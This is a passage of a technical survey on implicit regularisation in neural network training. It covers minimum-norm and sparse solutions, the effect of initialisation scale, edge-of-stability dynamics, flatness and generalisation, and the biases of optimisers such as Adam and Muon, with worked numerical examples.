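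| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 9.00 | 0.01 | 9.01 |

A model that always predicts zero has an error of 1.09. The minimum-norm fit has about eight times that error when the number of examples nearly equals the number of weights. Varma and Hassibi prove that, for these data, the smallest Euclidean norm is the best choice among the broad class of preferences that minimise a sum of convex penalties, one per weight. Switching to another preference in this class would therefore not help, and the only remedy is to stop fitting the noise exactly.

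For inputs with unequal variances and Gaussian true weights, the best preference is usually a different one. It penalises the squared weight on a direction of variance λ in proportion to

λ / (λ + σ²/(1 − δ)).

Without noise, this factor is 1 for every direction, so the Euclidean norm is optimal again. With σ = 0.7 and δ = 0.5, it is 0.80 for a direction of variance 4 and 0.09 for one of variance 0.1, so the optimal fit puts more of the noise in directions that have little effect on predictions. In numerical results for inputs with these two variances, the minimum-norm fit was close to optimal at σ = 0.3 but far from it at σ = 0.7.

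Favouring solutions that match the true structure can also make results worse. When only 30 per cent of the true weights were non-zero, minimising the sum of absolute weights, which favours sparse solutions, beat minimising the Euclidean norm for some values of δ at σ = 0.3. At σ = 0.7 it did much worse, because the harm from amplifying the noise outweighed the benefit of recovering the pattern better.

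These formulas assume linear models and Gaussian inputs, and computing the best preference requires knowing the noise level and the distribution of the true weights. Varma and Hassibi also cite an experiment in which researchers trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10. A variant of SGD that favours a small ℓ₁₀ norm, which mainly penalises the largest weights, classified new images more accurately than ordinary SGD.

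### Whether this is Occam's razor

Many theorists describe the preference for small norms or smooth functions as a form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Sterkenburg and colleagues break this explanation of generalisation into three claims: training favours some perfect fits over others, the favoured fits are simple, and simple fits predict well. They argue that the third claim lacks support.

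The guarantee from classical learning theory depends on the simplicity of a whole class of functions, measured by how few arbitrary labellings the class can fit. A simple class can contain complicated functions. For example, ten functions with very long formulas form a simple class because there are only ten of them. The functions sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but their class is infinitely complex because it can fit every labelling of suitably chosen sets of points, however large.

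Small norm, by contrast, is a property of a single function, and it depends on how the function is written. Suppose the second input in the two-weight example is a length of 2 centimetres. In millimetres it is 20, and the minimum-norm fit becomes roughly (0.012, 0.249). For a new case with inputs 1 and 0, the model predicts 1 if trained on centimetres and 0.012 if trained on millimetres. The change of units affects which function has the smallest norm, but not the facts or the set of functions the model can represent.

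One objection is that theorists have proved bounds on the error of networks with small norms or large margins. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such bounds use the norm to pick out a class of functions and then apply the classical argument to that class. For networks that fit their data perfectly, the bounds are also typically too weak to rule out any error rate.

They consider three ways to support the third claim and endorse none of them. The first is to assume that the world is simple, but the success of machine learning cannot be evidence for this, since that success is what needs explaining. The second is to say that people collect and label data in ways that create simple patterns, though this is less plausible for text taken from the internet. The third is to give up on a general principle and justify each preference only for a particular kind of data. Some philosophers have done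 this for photographs, whose statistical regularities seem to suit deep networks.

The third approach fits the evidence best. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Teney and colleagues' finding that the bias of ReLU networks toward simple functions is close to optimal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. They also cite Shamir's theorem that fitting noise harmlessly on one learning problem can rule out doing so on others. Bartlett and colleagues' result is also limited, because it connects small norm to good predictions only for inputs with a particular spread of variances.

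## Small starting weights and the pull towards sparse and low-rank solutions

If the single training example requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, a linear model that starts from zero ends at (1, 2), the perfect fit with the smallest Euclidean norm. That result assumes gradient descent adjusts w₁ and w₂ directly. If the model computes each coefficient from other weights, as a network with several layers does, it can represent the same functions, but training may end at a different one, depending on how large the weights are at the start.

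### Coefficients built from squares

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, write each coefficient as wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ² and train u and v. This is equivalent to a diagonal linear network, a two-layer network without nonlinear functions in which each hidden unit receives a single input. Every uᵢ and vᵢ starts at the same value α, so the network initially outputs zero for every input. With u alone, this would require starting at u = 0, where the gradient is zero and training could not begin.

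Let gᵢ be the slope of the loss with respect to wᵢ. By the chain rule, gradient flow changes uᵢ at the rate −2uᵢgᵢ and vᵢ at the rate 2vᵢgᵢ. The product uᵢvᵢ therefore stays at α². Since (u² + v²)² = (u² − v²)² + 4u²v², each coefficient changes at the rate

dwᵢ/dt = −4 √(wᵢ² + 4α⁴) gᵢ.

Direct training would give −gᵢ. The extra factor is almost the same for all coefficients while they are much smaller than α², so with a large α, training follows almost the same path as direct training but at a different speed. With a tiny α, the factor is soon close to 4|wᵢ|, so a coefficient that has already grown moves faster than the others and its lead widens.

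A theorem that Min and colleagues review identifies the end point. Suppose the coefficients follow

dw/dt = −[∇²ψ(w)]⁻¹ g

for some convex function ψ, where ∇²ψ is its matrix of second derivatives. Theorists call this an implicit mirror flow, because it is gradient flow with a different measure of distance. If training on the squared error converges to a perfect fit, that fit minimises, among all perfect fits, the Bregman divergence from the starting point w(0):

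D(w, w(0)) = ψ(w) − ψ(w(0)) − ∇ψ(w(0))·(w − w(0)).

The divergence is the gap between ψ and its linear approximation around the starting weights. For ψ = ½‖w‖² it is half the squared distance from those weights, which recovers the minimum-norm theorem. The proof is similar to the earlier one. Along the path, ∇ψ(w) changes at the rate −g, so its total change is a weighted sum of the training inputs, just as the displacement was in that proof. This is the first-order condition for minimizing the divergence, and it is sufficient because the problem is convex.

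For the difference of squares, ψ is a sum with one term per coefficient. Each term has first derivative ¼ arcsinh(w/(2α²)) and second derivative 1/(4√(w² + 4α⁴)). In the example, the inputs are 1 and 2, so arcsinh(w₂/(2α²)) must be twice arcsinh(w₁/(2α²)). This condition and w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 together determine the end point.

| Starting weight α | w₁ | w₂ | Sum of absolute values | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
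| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.04 | 2.96 | 2.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 2.42 | 2.58 | 2.43 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.49 | 2.51 | 2.49 |
| Limit α → 0 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

For large α, ψ is nearly proportional to w², and training minimises the Euclidean norm. As α tends to zero, ψ becomes proportional to |w|, and training minimises the sum of absolute values, known as the ℓ₁ norm. This favours sparse solutions, in which many coefficients are zero. Each unit of w₂ adds 2 to the output and each unit of w₁ adds 1, so the fit with the smallest ℓ₁ norm uses w₂ alone. The fit with the smallest Euclidean norm uses both, because a small amount of w₁ adds almost nothing to the sum of squares and reduces the w₂ needed.

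### How small the start must be

Sparse solutions help when only a few of the true coefficients are non-zero. Suppose r of d coefficients are non-zero and the inputs are random. Training fits the data perfectly from either tiny or large starting weights, but according to Woodworth and colleagues, predicting well takes on the order of r log d examples with a tiny start and on the order of d with a large one. With r = 5 and d = 10,000, that is about 46 examples compared with 10,000, ignoring constants.

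Woodworth and colleagues find that a moderately large α comes close to the smallest Euclidean norm, but that coming close to the smallest ℓ₁ norm can require an exponentially small α. This difficulty doesn't show up in the example above because one input is twice the other. If the constraint were w₁ + 1.1w₂ = 5, the sparse fit would be (0, 4.55), and reducing w₁ to a hundredth of w₂ would take an α of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Woodworth and colleagues suggest that the need for such a small α is why the limiting behaviour has been hard to see clearly in experiments on related matrix problems.

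Extra layers speed up the approach to the ℓ₁ norm as α shrinks. The relative sizes of the starting weights also matter. If uᵢ and vᵢ start at αaᵢ, training with a large α finds the solution with the smallest sum of wᵢ²/aᵢ². With two layers, the effect of the aᵢ vanishes as α tends to zero. Min and colleagues note that in some deeper diagonal networks the effect remains, and training then minimises a weighted sum of absolute values. The choice of starting weights can therefore still favour some inputs over others, however small those weights are.

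These results concern gradient flow. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) extends them to gradient descent and SGD with any number of layers. The end point still solves the same kind of minimisation problem, but with altered starting weights. The alteration depends on the step sizes and the whole path of training. The paper's bound on the resulting error is proportional to the step size, whereas an earlier approach needed exponentially small steps.

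### Large singular values come first

Low rank is the matrix counterpart of sparsity. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, each multiplied by a positive number called a singular value, and the rank is the number of terms in the sum.

Min and colleagues describe how training builds up such a sum when it learns a symmetric matrix Y, with no negative eigenvalues, as a product W = UUᵀ. The loss is ¼‖Y − UUᵀ‖², the sum of squared errors over all entries divided by four. Suppose U starts aligned with the singular directions of Y, and let α now be the starting size of every singular value of W, so that the weights in U are of order √α. Each singular value s of W then approaches its target σ independently of the others, at the rate

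ds/dt = 2s(σ − s).

At first s grows in proportion to e^(2σt), so it reaches a size comparable to σ at time t ≈ (1/(2σ)) log(1/α). When α is one millionth, this time is about 2.3 for σ = 3 and 6.9 for σ = 1.

| Time | Singular value with target 3 | Singular value with target 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.00005 |
| 3 | 2.87 | 0.0004 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 3.00 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 3.00 | 0.98 |

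At time 5, W is almost exactly the best rank-one approximation of Y. Theorists call this incremental learning. If gradient flow instead acts directly on the entries of W, with the usual squared error and a start near zero, then W = Y(1 − e^(−t)). At any moment, all singular values have reached the same fraction of their final values, so there is no low-rank stage.

The aligned start simplifies the analysis but is not required. From a small random start, UUᵀ is negligible at first and U changes at the rate YU, so its component along the largest singular direction of Y grows fastest. W therefore lines up with that direction and fits that part of Y, then the process repeats with what remains. Min and colleagues cite a rigorous proof of this sequence for a harder problem, in which training uses only certain weighted sums of the entries of Y.

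If the training data include every entry of Y, W ends at Y regardless of the order in which its singular values grow. The order affects the end point only when the data don't determine the whole matrix, as in matrix completion, where missing entries must be filled in from known ones. Training may then fit all the known entries before the smaller singular values have had time to grow.

### Adding more factors

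*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) studies matrix completion with a deep linear network, a product of N matrices W = W_N ⋯ W₁, each large enough to leave the rank of W unrestricted. It shows that each singular value σ of W changes at a rate proportional to σ^(2 − 2/N). If two singular values are 0.01 and 0.001 and the loss pulls on both equally, the larger one grows 10 times as fast with two factors, 22 times as fast with three and 32 times as fast with four. More factors therefore strengthen the tendency towards low rank.

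Their experiments are consistent with this. They took random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 or 10, revealed some of the entries and trained from small random weights. When they revealed few entries, products of three or four matrices filled in the rest much more accurately than products of two. All depths did well when they revealed many.

Arora and colleagues also tested whether training implicitly minimises a simple quantity. The leading candidate was the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values and the matrix version of the ℓ₁ norm. Gunasekar and colleagues had conjectured that two-factor training from tiny weights finds the perfect fit with the smallest nuclear norm. They had proved this for the special case where the matrices that define the measurements commute (their order of multiplication does not matter) and training converges to a perfect fit. Arora and colleagues extended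 the proof to any number of factors. If the special case were typical, depth (the number of factors) would make no difference, but in the experiments it did.

They therefore compared trained matrix products with the matrix of smallest nuclear norm that fit the known entries. With enough known entries, the two nearly coincided. With few known entries, the trained product had a larger nuclear norm but a lower effective rank, a continuous version of rank that discounts tiny singular values, and it filled in the missing entries more accurately. So the earlier agreement with the nuclear norm may have arisen only because the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm in those problems also had the lowest rank.

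### A problem in which every norm grows

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a much stronger counterexample in a 2 × 2 matrix. The top-right and bottom-left entries are 1, the bottom-right entry is 0, and the top-left entry x is missing. The determinant is x·0 − 1·1 = −1 for every x. But they prove that gradient flow on a product of two or more matrices never changes the sign of the determinant, provided the factors start balanced in size. If the determinant starts positive, training can approach zero loss but never reach a perfect fit.

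A positive determinant means that x times the bottom-right entry exceeds the product of the other two. Once all three known entries are within 0.01 of their targets, that product is at least 0.98 and the bottom-right entry is at most 0.01 in size, so x must be larger than 98 in absolute value. As the loss tends to zero, x grows without limit in absolute value, and so does every norm of the matrix. Minimising the common matrix norms, including the nuclear norm, would instead give x = 0.

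However, the completed matrix gets closer to rank one as x grows from 0. Its two singular values multiply to 1 for any x. Both equal 1 at x = 0, while at x = 100 they are about 100 and 0.01.

Common random starts give a positive determinant half the time, and making the starting weights smaller does not change its sign. Razin and Cohen's proof that the loss tends to zero covers only the case of two factors whose product starts as a small multiple of the identity matrix. For other cases they rely on experiments, in which x grew as the loss fell, most clearly with three or more factors. The result weakens smoothly if the bottom-right entry is a small number ε instead of 0. The missing entry then has to reach a size of about 1/|ε|, which is finite but can be far from the value that minimises a given norm.

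The theorem excludes every norm, but not every function, as the hidden objective of matrix factorisation. In the diagonal network, for example, training at a finite α minimises a function that is not a norm but describes the end point exactly. Min and colleagues caution, however, that a suitable function ψ exists only for very specific network structures. Razin and Cohen propose that training instead lowers the rank, though perhaps only locally, because finding the matrix of lowest rank is computationally hard in the worst case.

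Rank does not work as a universal objective either, as an example in Arora and colleagues' paper implies. Training from a tiny multiple of the identity, if it converges to a perfect fit, ends at the diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1, 0, …, 0. The data would also fit with any ε between 0 and 1 in the two off-diagonal entries of the top-left 2×2 block, which changes the first two singular values to 1 + ε and 1 − ε. Because the constraints are linear, ε = 1 fits as well and gives a matrix of rank one, yet training ends at rank two. The symmetric start is special, but the example shows that the preference depends on the start and the measurements as well as on the architecture. For matrix factorisation, the order in which singular values grow is a better guide to the end point than any single quantity yet proposed.

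### Non-linear networks

Woodworth and colleagues report a similar shift between large and small starting weights in deep ReLU networks, though their exact formula covers only the linear models. For two-layer ReLU networks that separate two classes, Min and colleagues describe an early phase in which the weights stay tiny while each hidden unit turns towards the centre of one class. The units then grow in roughly those directions, so the first layer ends up with low rank.

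*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) studies deeper homogeneous networks, such as ReLU networks without offsets. When the weights are tiny, the output is close to zero, so the errors almost equal the labels. Gradient flow then mainly increases the correlation between the outputs and the labels. The weights barely grow during this phase, but their direction settles. With L layers of ReLU units and starting weights of scale δ, the phase lasts on the order of 1/δ^(L−2). For three layers, starting weights ten times smaller make the phase ten times longer, as in the earlier example with one weight per layer.

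The weights approach a direction in which each hidden ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal total size, so if one set is zero, the other is too. In experiments, the weights of many units dropped to almost zero. The network's weights then move away from the origin and approach a saddle point where only the remaining units are active.

Kumar and Haupt's new theorem shows that gradient flow lingers near a saddle of this kind, while the weights of the inactive units stay small and their direction settles, just as at the origin. In their experiments, training then moved on to another saddle with more units active. The loss in such runs stays level for long stretches and drops sharply in between. If this pattern holds throughout training, a network adds units only as needed, which is a non-linear analogue of learning singular values one by one. But Kumar and Haupt do not prove what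 happens after training escapes a saddle, and they describe the full sequence in deep networks as an open problem. Most proofs for non-linear networks are for shallow ones and special data, such as nearly perpendicular inputs.

They also turn the pattern into a training method that starts with one unit per layer, trains that network, adds a unit with carefully chosen weights and trains again.

### Estimating hidden preferences from trained weights

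An alternative to deriving the preference is to measure it. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, start from the fact that practical training often stops where the slope of the loss is not quite zero. They suppose that the final weights θ minimise the loss plus an unknown penalty R. The two slopes must then cancel:

∇R(θ) = −∇L(θ).

The researcher can compute the right-hand side. They choose a family of penalties, such as λ‖θ‖², and find the λ for which the two sides match best across all weights. A score then measures the share of the squared slope that the fitted penalty accounts for.

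Rudoler and colleagues tested the method on several problems where the correct penalty was known. They trained ReLU networks with explicit penalties on the absolute and squared weights, and the method recovered the penalty strengths accurately when they were intermediate, but not when they were very weak or very strong. In linear regression, it recovered the quadratic penalty that theory predicts for early stopping, including how this penalty weakens as training continues.

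They then applied it to dropout. For linear models, theory links dropout to a penalty on squared weights. They trained 480 ReLU networks, with different widths, depths and dropout rates, on the MNIST handwritten digits. In narrower networks, the fitted λ rose sharply at high dropout rates, but the penalty explained only a small part of the slope.

A retraining test was more decisive. Rudoler and colleagues retrained ten networks with three hidden layers and a dropout rate of 0.3 from the same starting weights, replacing dropout with the fitted penalty. Median accuracy on new digits was 98.35 per cent with dropout, 97.85 per cent with the penalty and 97.86 per cent with neither. The penalty reproduced none of the benefit of dropout, although all the networks classified every training example correctly. Rudoler and colleagues conclude that a single penalty on squared weights does not fully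 describe dropout. A richer family of penalties might do better, but different penalties can have the same slope at the trained weights, so one trained network is not enough to distinguish them.

The method also does little to explain which perfect fit plain gradient descent reaches. The slope of the loss is zero at both (1, 2) and (0, 2.5), so the estimated penalty is zero at both, even though large starting weights lead to the first and tiny ones to the second.

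## Step size, noise and the choice of optimiser

Most theorems about small norm, wide margin and low rank assume gradient flow or very small steps. Practitioners take much larger steps because training would otherwise be too slow. They also estimate the gradient from small batches and often use an optimiser other than plain gradient descent. Each of these choices can change which solution training reaches.

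### How large a step training can take

Near a minimum or a saddle, a gradient step with step size η multiplies the displacement x along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1, x shrinks when λ is between 0 and 20. At λ = 25 the factor is −1.5, so x changes sign and its magnitude grows by half at every step. Gradient descent is therefore unstable along any direction with curvature above 2/η, while gradient flow has no such limit.

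In a linear model, the curvature is the same everywhere. For example, the loss (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)² has a sharpness (largest curvature) of 10 at every point. The step size therefore determines whether training converges, but not which perfect fit it reaches. A network's curvature varies with its weights, so training with a given step size can converge to some perfect fits but not others.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that sharpness tends to rise during full-batch training, an effect they call progressive sharpening. When they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with practically infinitesimal steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Gradient descent would need a step size below 0.0009 to stay stable at that peak.

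With larger steps, the sharpness reaches 2/η during training. In one run with η = 0.01, it rose to 200, and the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction. The oscillations grew until the loss spiked about 215 steps later, but training did not diverge. The sharpness then hovered at or just above 200, while the loss rose and fell from step to step but declined over the long run. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness immediately began to rise again, until it reached the new limit of 300.

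Smaller steps would avoid the edge, but training would require more steps. In one comparison, training took 3,700 steps at a stable step size and 1,000 at a larger one. Convergence proofs based on the descent lemma apply only when the curvature stays below 2/η, so they do not cover training at the edge.

Theorists have not established why sharpness rises. The rise is smaller in wider networks and disappears in the kernel regime, where the curvature barely changes. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes the rise as a property of the model that appears only when the sharpness at which training would settle is higher than the starting sharpness.

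### Why training does not diverge

Min and colleagues explain the recovery with a loss that has two weights, L(a, b) = e^(−a)b². Every point with b = 0 is a global minimum, so the minima form the floor of a valley. The curvature across the valley is 2e^(−a), which falls as a grows. A gradient step changes the weights to

b − 2ηe^(−a)b and a + ηe^(−a)b².

Suppose training starts at a = 0 and b = 0.1 with η = 1.25. The curvature is then 2, above the limit of 2/η = 1.6.

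| Step | b | Curvature across the valley | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 1.92 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 1.63 | 0.124 |
| 5 | −0.40 | 1.39 | 0.114 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 1.21 | 0.054 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 1.11 | 0.002 |

At first b grows and changes sign at every step. The change in a is proportional to b², so it is always positive, and larger swings in b push the weights faster towards the flat end of the valley. By step 5 the curvature is below 1.6 and the swings begin to shrink. Gradient flow from the same start would end at a curvature of 1.995. Both runs reach zero loss, but the large steps lead to a flatter minimum. For this loss, Min and colleagues prove that gradient descent becomes stable within a bounded number of steps, 21 in this case, and then converges.

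*Self-Stabilization* (2022), by Damian, Nichani and Lee, derives the same mechanism for general losses. Let S be the sharpness, u the sharpest direction, and x the current displacement along u from a point w on the valley floor. The gradient at the displaced point is then

∇L(w) + xS(w)u + ½x²∇S(w),

plus smaller terms. The middle term causes the swings and changes sign with x. The last term contains x², so it always has the same sign, and a step against it lowers the sharpness. A quadratic approximation of the loss has constant curvature and so lacks this term, which is why the classical analysis predicts divergence.

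In a real network, progressive sharpening then raises S again and the cycle repeats. Zhu, Wang and colleagues constructed a simple function with this behaviour and proved that training on it ends with a sharpness just below 2/η (*Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, 2022). In a 2026 talk, *How Does Gradient Descent Work?*, Cohen argued that self-stabilisation is a generic behaviour of gradient descent and that progressive sharpening is what distinguishes deep learning.

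### The time-averaged path

Several directions are often unstable at once, and their swings can interact chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore model only the average path. With one unstable direction, x averages to zero over the swings, but x² has a positive average, σ². The averaged weights then follow

dw/dt = −η [∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)].

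The value of σ² follows from the observation that sharpness stays at 2/η. The loss gradient alone would raise S at the rate −η∇S·∇L, while the swings lower it at the rate ½ησ²‖∇S‖². These cancel when

σ² = −2 ∇S·∇L / ‖∇S‖².

This path, called the central flow, follows the downhill direction after removing the part that would increase the sharpness. If moving downhill would already lower the sharpness, σ² is zero and the path is ordinary gradient flow. The loss never rises along the central flow. The measured loss can still fluctuate because the actual weights swing between the valley walls, while the averaged weights stay near the floor.

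To test the prediction, Cohen and colleagues ran gradient descent and the central flow from the same starting weights. They trained six small architectures, including a convolutional network, a transformer and a recurrent network, on a subset of CIFAR-10 or a synthetic sorting task. The two paths generally stayed close, whereas gradient flow drifted away. The central flow also predicted the size of the swings and the smoothed loss curve.

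The predictions were less accurate for very large steps, after large spikes in the loss and for networks with ReLU units. They were generally more accurate with squared error than with cross-entropy, the many-class version of the logistic loss. The derivation is informal and covers only full-batch training without momentum. Within those limits, the central flow clarifies the role of the step size, which sets the speed of training and confines the weights to regions where the sharpness is at most 2/η. Training still follows local slopes within those regions, so this account doesn't guarantee that training reaches the lowest loss.

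### What the sharpness limit means for the function

A limit on sharpness matters for predictions only if it restricts the function that the network computes. Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, proved such a restriction for networks with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU units. Take half the average squared error as the loss, and let f be a function that fits every training example and has no kinks exactly at a training point. Among all settings of the weights that compute f, even the flattest has a sharpness of at least

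1 + 2∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx.

The integral measures bending, and g is a weighting that depends on the training inputs. Gradient descent and SGD can remain stably at a minimum only if its sharpness is at most 2/η, so any function they settle on satisfies

∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½.

If the training inputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3, for example, g(1.5) is about 0.28. The slope of f can then change by at most 34 at x = 1.5 when the step size η is 0.1, and by at most 5.4 when η is 0.5. In an experiment, Mulayoff and colleagues tripled the step size when training was close to a minimum. The loss jumped, and training ended at a different minimum, where the function was smoother.

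Unlike Jin and Montúfar's theorem for very wide networks, the bound holds for any starting weights. But it only rules out some functions and does not determine which of the remaining ones training will reach. The weighting g is also small near the outermost training points and zero beyond them, so the bound does not limit how much the function bends outside the range of the data.

### What small batches add

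The slope that SGD computes from a batch equals the full slope plus noise that averages to zero. The noise can still have a lasting effect because the fluctuations it causes penalise curvature, as the swings of full-batch training do. Cohen explains that SGD fluctuates even when the sharpness is below 2/η, so the penalty starts earlier and keeps the sharpness lower. In the 2021 experiments, sharpness did not settle at a single level under SGD, but larger steps and smaller batches kept it lower.

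Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) review another description of the effect in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*. For moderately small steps, SGD approximately follows gradient flow on the original loss plus a penalty, which is η/4 times the average squared length of the batch gradients. Suppose there are two batches, and the slopes for a single weight are 3 and −1. The full slope is 1, as is its square, but the average of the squared batch slopes is 5. The extra 4 is the variance between batches, so SGD favours paths on which different examples give similar gradients. With squared error, every batch gradient is zero at a perfect fit, so the penalty is zero there too. The penalty therefore affects the route training takes but does not rank the perfect fits.

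If this penalty accounts for the benefit of noise, adding it explicitly should make the noise unnecessary. Geiping and colleagues tested this by adding the penalty and training ResNet-18 on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images at every step. The network classified 95.68 per cent of held-out images correctly, comparable to a strong SGD baseline when both used data augmentation. Accuracy still exceeded 95 per cent when they also removed random augmentation, which left no randomness in the training steps.

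Matching SGD with full-batch training required more training steps, a cap on the length of the gradient and explicit regularisation. With default settings, full-batch training gave sharp solutions that neither fitted the training data well nor generalised well. The result therefore shows that batch noise is not necessary for good predictions, at least on this task, but not that plain gradient descent has an equally useful implicit bias, because the designers wrote part of the preference for solutions that generalise into the objective.

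Language-model training uses both small batches and adaptive optimisers, so sharpness alone no longer determines stability. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the real loss around a checkpoint with its quadratic approximation and simulated training on it at different step sizes. They first removed the effect of negative curvature, which makes the quadratic model diverge at every step size. Along a direction with curvature λ = −1, for example, each step of size η multiplies any displacement by 1 + η. Without this correction, the quadratic model diverged in all their runs even though real training remained stable.

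With that effect removed, the approximation typically stayed stable at the actual step size but diverged at a slightly larger one, such as 1.2 times the actual size. Language models with up to 787 million weights were therefore often at the edge of stability during pretraining. They moved away from the edge when the step size became small enough, for example after the usual reduction late in training, or when the batch was below a critical size.

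### Whether flat solutions predict better

If large steps and noise both lead to flatter solutions, flatness might explain why trained networks predict well. One argument is that the loss on new data is a slightly shifted version of the training loss, and a small shift raises the loss less in a wide valley than in a narrow one. Another is that rounding the weights at a flat minimum raises the loss only slightly, so the network can be specified with a shorter description.

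*Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) cites a large comparison of more than 40 measures, in which those based on sharpness best predicted accuracy on new data. It also cites sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which lowers the loss throughout a small neighbourhood of the weights and improves accuracy on several tasks.

The main theoretical objection comes from *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017). Scaling one layer of a ReLU network up and the next down by the same factor changes its sharpness but not its function. For example, suppose a single unit computes v·max(0, wx) and the only training example has input 1 and output 1. With the loss (vw − 1)², the sharpness at a perfect fit is 2(v² + w²). This is 4 for v = w = 1 and about 200 for v = 10 and w = 0.1, although both networks give the same output for every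 input.

The objection shows that raw sharpness is not a good measure of how good a function is, but the stability results still hold. With η = 0.1, gradient descent could settle at the first setting but not at the second. The objection also doesn't apply to Mulayoff and colleagues' bound, which is based on the flattest way to compute each function.

Sharpness can also fall merely because a classifier becomes more confident. The logistic loss log(1 + e^(−w)) has curvature of about 0.20 at w = 1 and 0.00005 at w = 10, although the classifier makes the same decisions at both. Cohen and colleagues (2021) give this as the reason sharpness usually drops at the end of training with cross-entropy.

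*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested measures of sharpness that do not change under rescaling. These measures correlated clearly with accuracy in some restricted comparisons, such as among residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a particular kind of augmentation. The correlation was much weaker for vision transformers and disappeared when the study compared all models together. Rescaling is therefore not the only reason sharpness is a poor guide.

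Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, argue that some functions require sharper minima. In their synthetic classification tasks, a tighter decision boundary could increase sharpness even when the network generalised perfectly. In larger experiments, weight decay, data augmentation and even SAM often led to sharper minima, sometimes with better accuracy on new data. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) constructs convex problems in which flat minima generalise poorly, so minimising a sharpness-aware loss does not by itself guarantee good predictions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) suggests that flat minima may also fail when training data are scarce.

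The evidence supports flatness as a useful clue when comparing similar networks, but not as a general explanation of good predictions. Min and colleagues still describe the effect of this bias on generalisation as an open question.

### Other optimisers reach other solutions

Gradient descent measures a step by Euclidean distance. Sign descent instead limits the largest change in any single weight, so it moves every weight by the same amount, each in the direction that lowers the loss. Coordinate descent moves only the weight with the steepest slope. All three methods can fit w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 when they start from zero and take sufficiently small steps, but they reach different solutions.

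| Optimiser | End point | Quantity it minimises here | Prediction for inputs (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | Euclidean norm | 1 |
| Sign descent | (5/3, 5/3) | Largest absolute weight | 1.67 |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 2.5) | Sum of absolute weights | 0 |

The result for sign descent does not extend to every regression problem, because slopes can change sign during training when there are several examples. Suppose the data require w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + w₆ = 10 and w₅ − w₆ = 2. Starting from zero, sign descent ends with a largest weight of 2.6, although a perfect fit exists with no weight above 2.4.

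Adam is closely related to sign descent. It divides a running average of each weight's slope by the square root of a running average of the squared slope. When the slope changes slowly, this ratio is close to +1 or −1, whatever the slope's size. Muon, a newer optimiser, applies a similar idea to whole matrices. It sets all the singular values of the averaged gradient matrix to 1, so every direction in the matrix receives an equally large update. If w₁ and w₂ are the diagonal entries of a matrix that starts at zero, Muon also ends with both equal to 5/3. This is the solution with the smallest spectral norm (the matrix's largest singular value).

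For classification, *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) proves that each optimiser is biased towards solutions with a large margin relative to a particular norm of the weights. For Adam that norm is the largest absolute weight, and for Muon it is built from the spectral norms of the weight matrices. Like Lyu and Li's theorem for gradient descent, the result guarantees only a stationary point of the margin-maximisation problem. The proofs also assume smooth units and a step size that shrinks during training.

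Implementation details can change which solution an optimiser tends towards. Practical versions of Muon only approximately orthogonalise each update, using a few rounds of Newton–Schulz iteration and a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that in linear classification of separable data, these choices make Muon approach the same maximum-margin direction as gradient descent, with the margin measured relative to the Euclidean norm of the matrix entries.

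This probably happens because the gradient shrinks towards zero as the classifier's confidence grows, until the constant is much larger than the gradient. The iteration then starts from tiny singular values. One standard version replaces each singular value s by 1.5s − 0.5s³, which multiplies a tiny s by about 1.5. Five rounds turn 0.001 and 0.0001 into about 0.0076 and 0.00076. The ratio is still ten to one, as in an ordinary gradient step, whereas the exact operation would make both values 1. Wu and colleagues show that Muon recovers its spectral preference if the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the training time.

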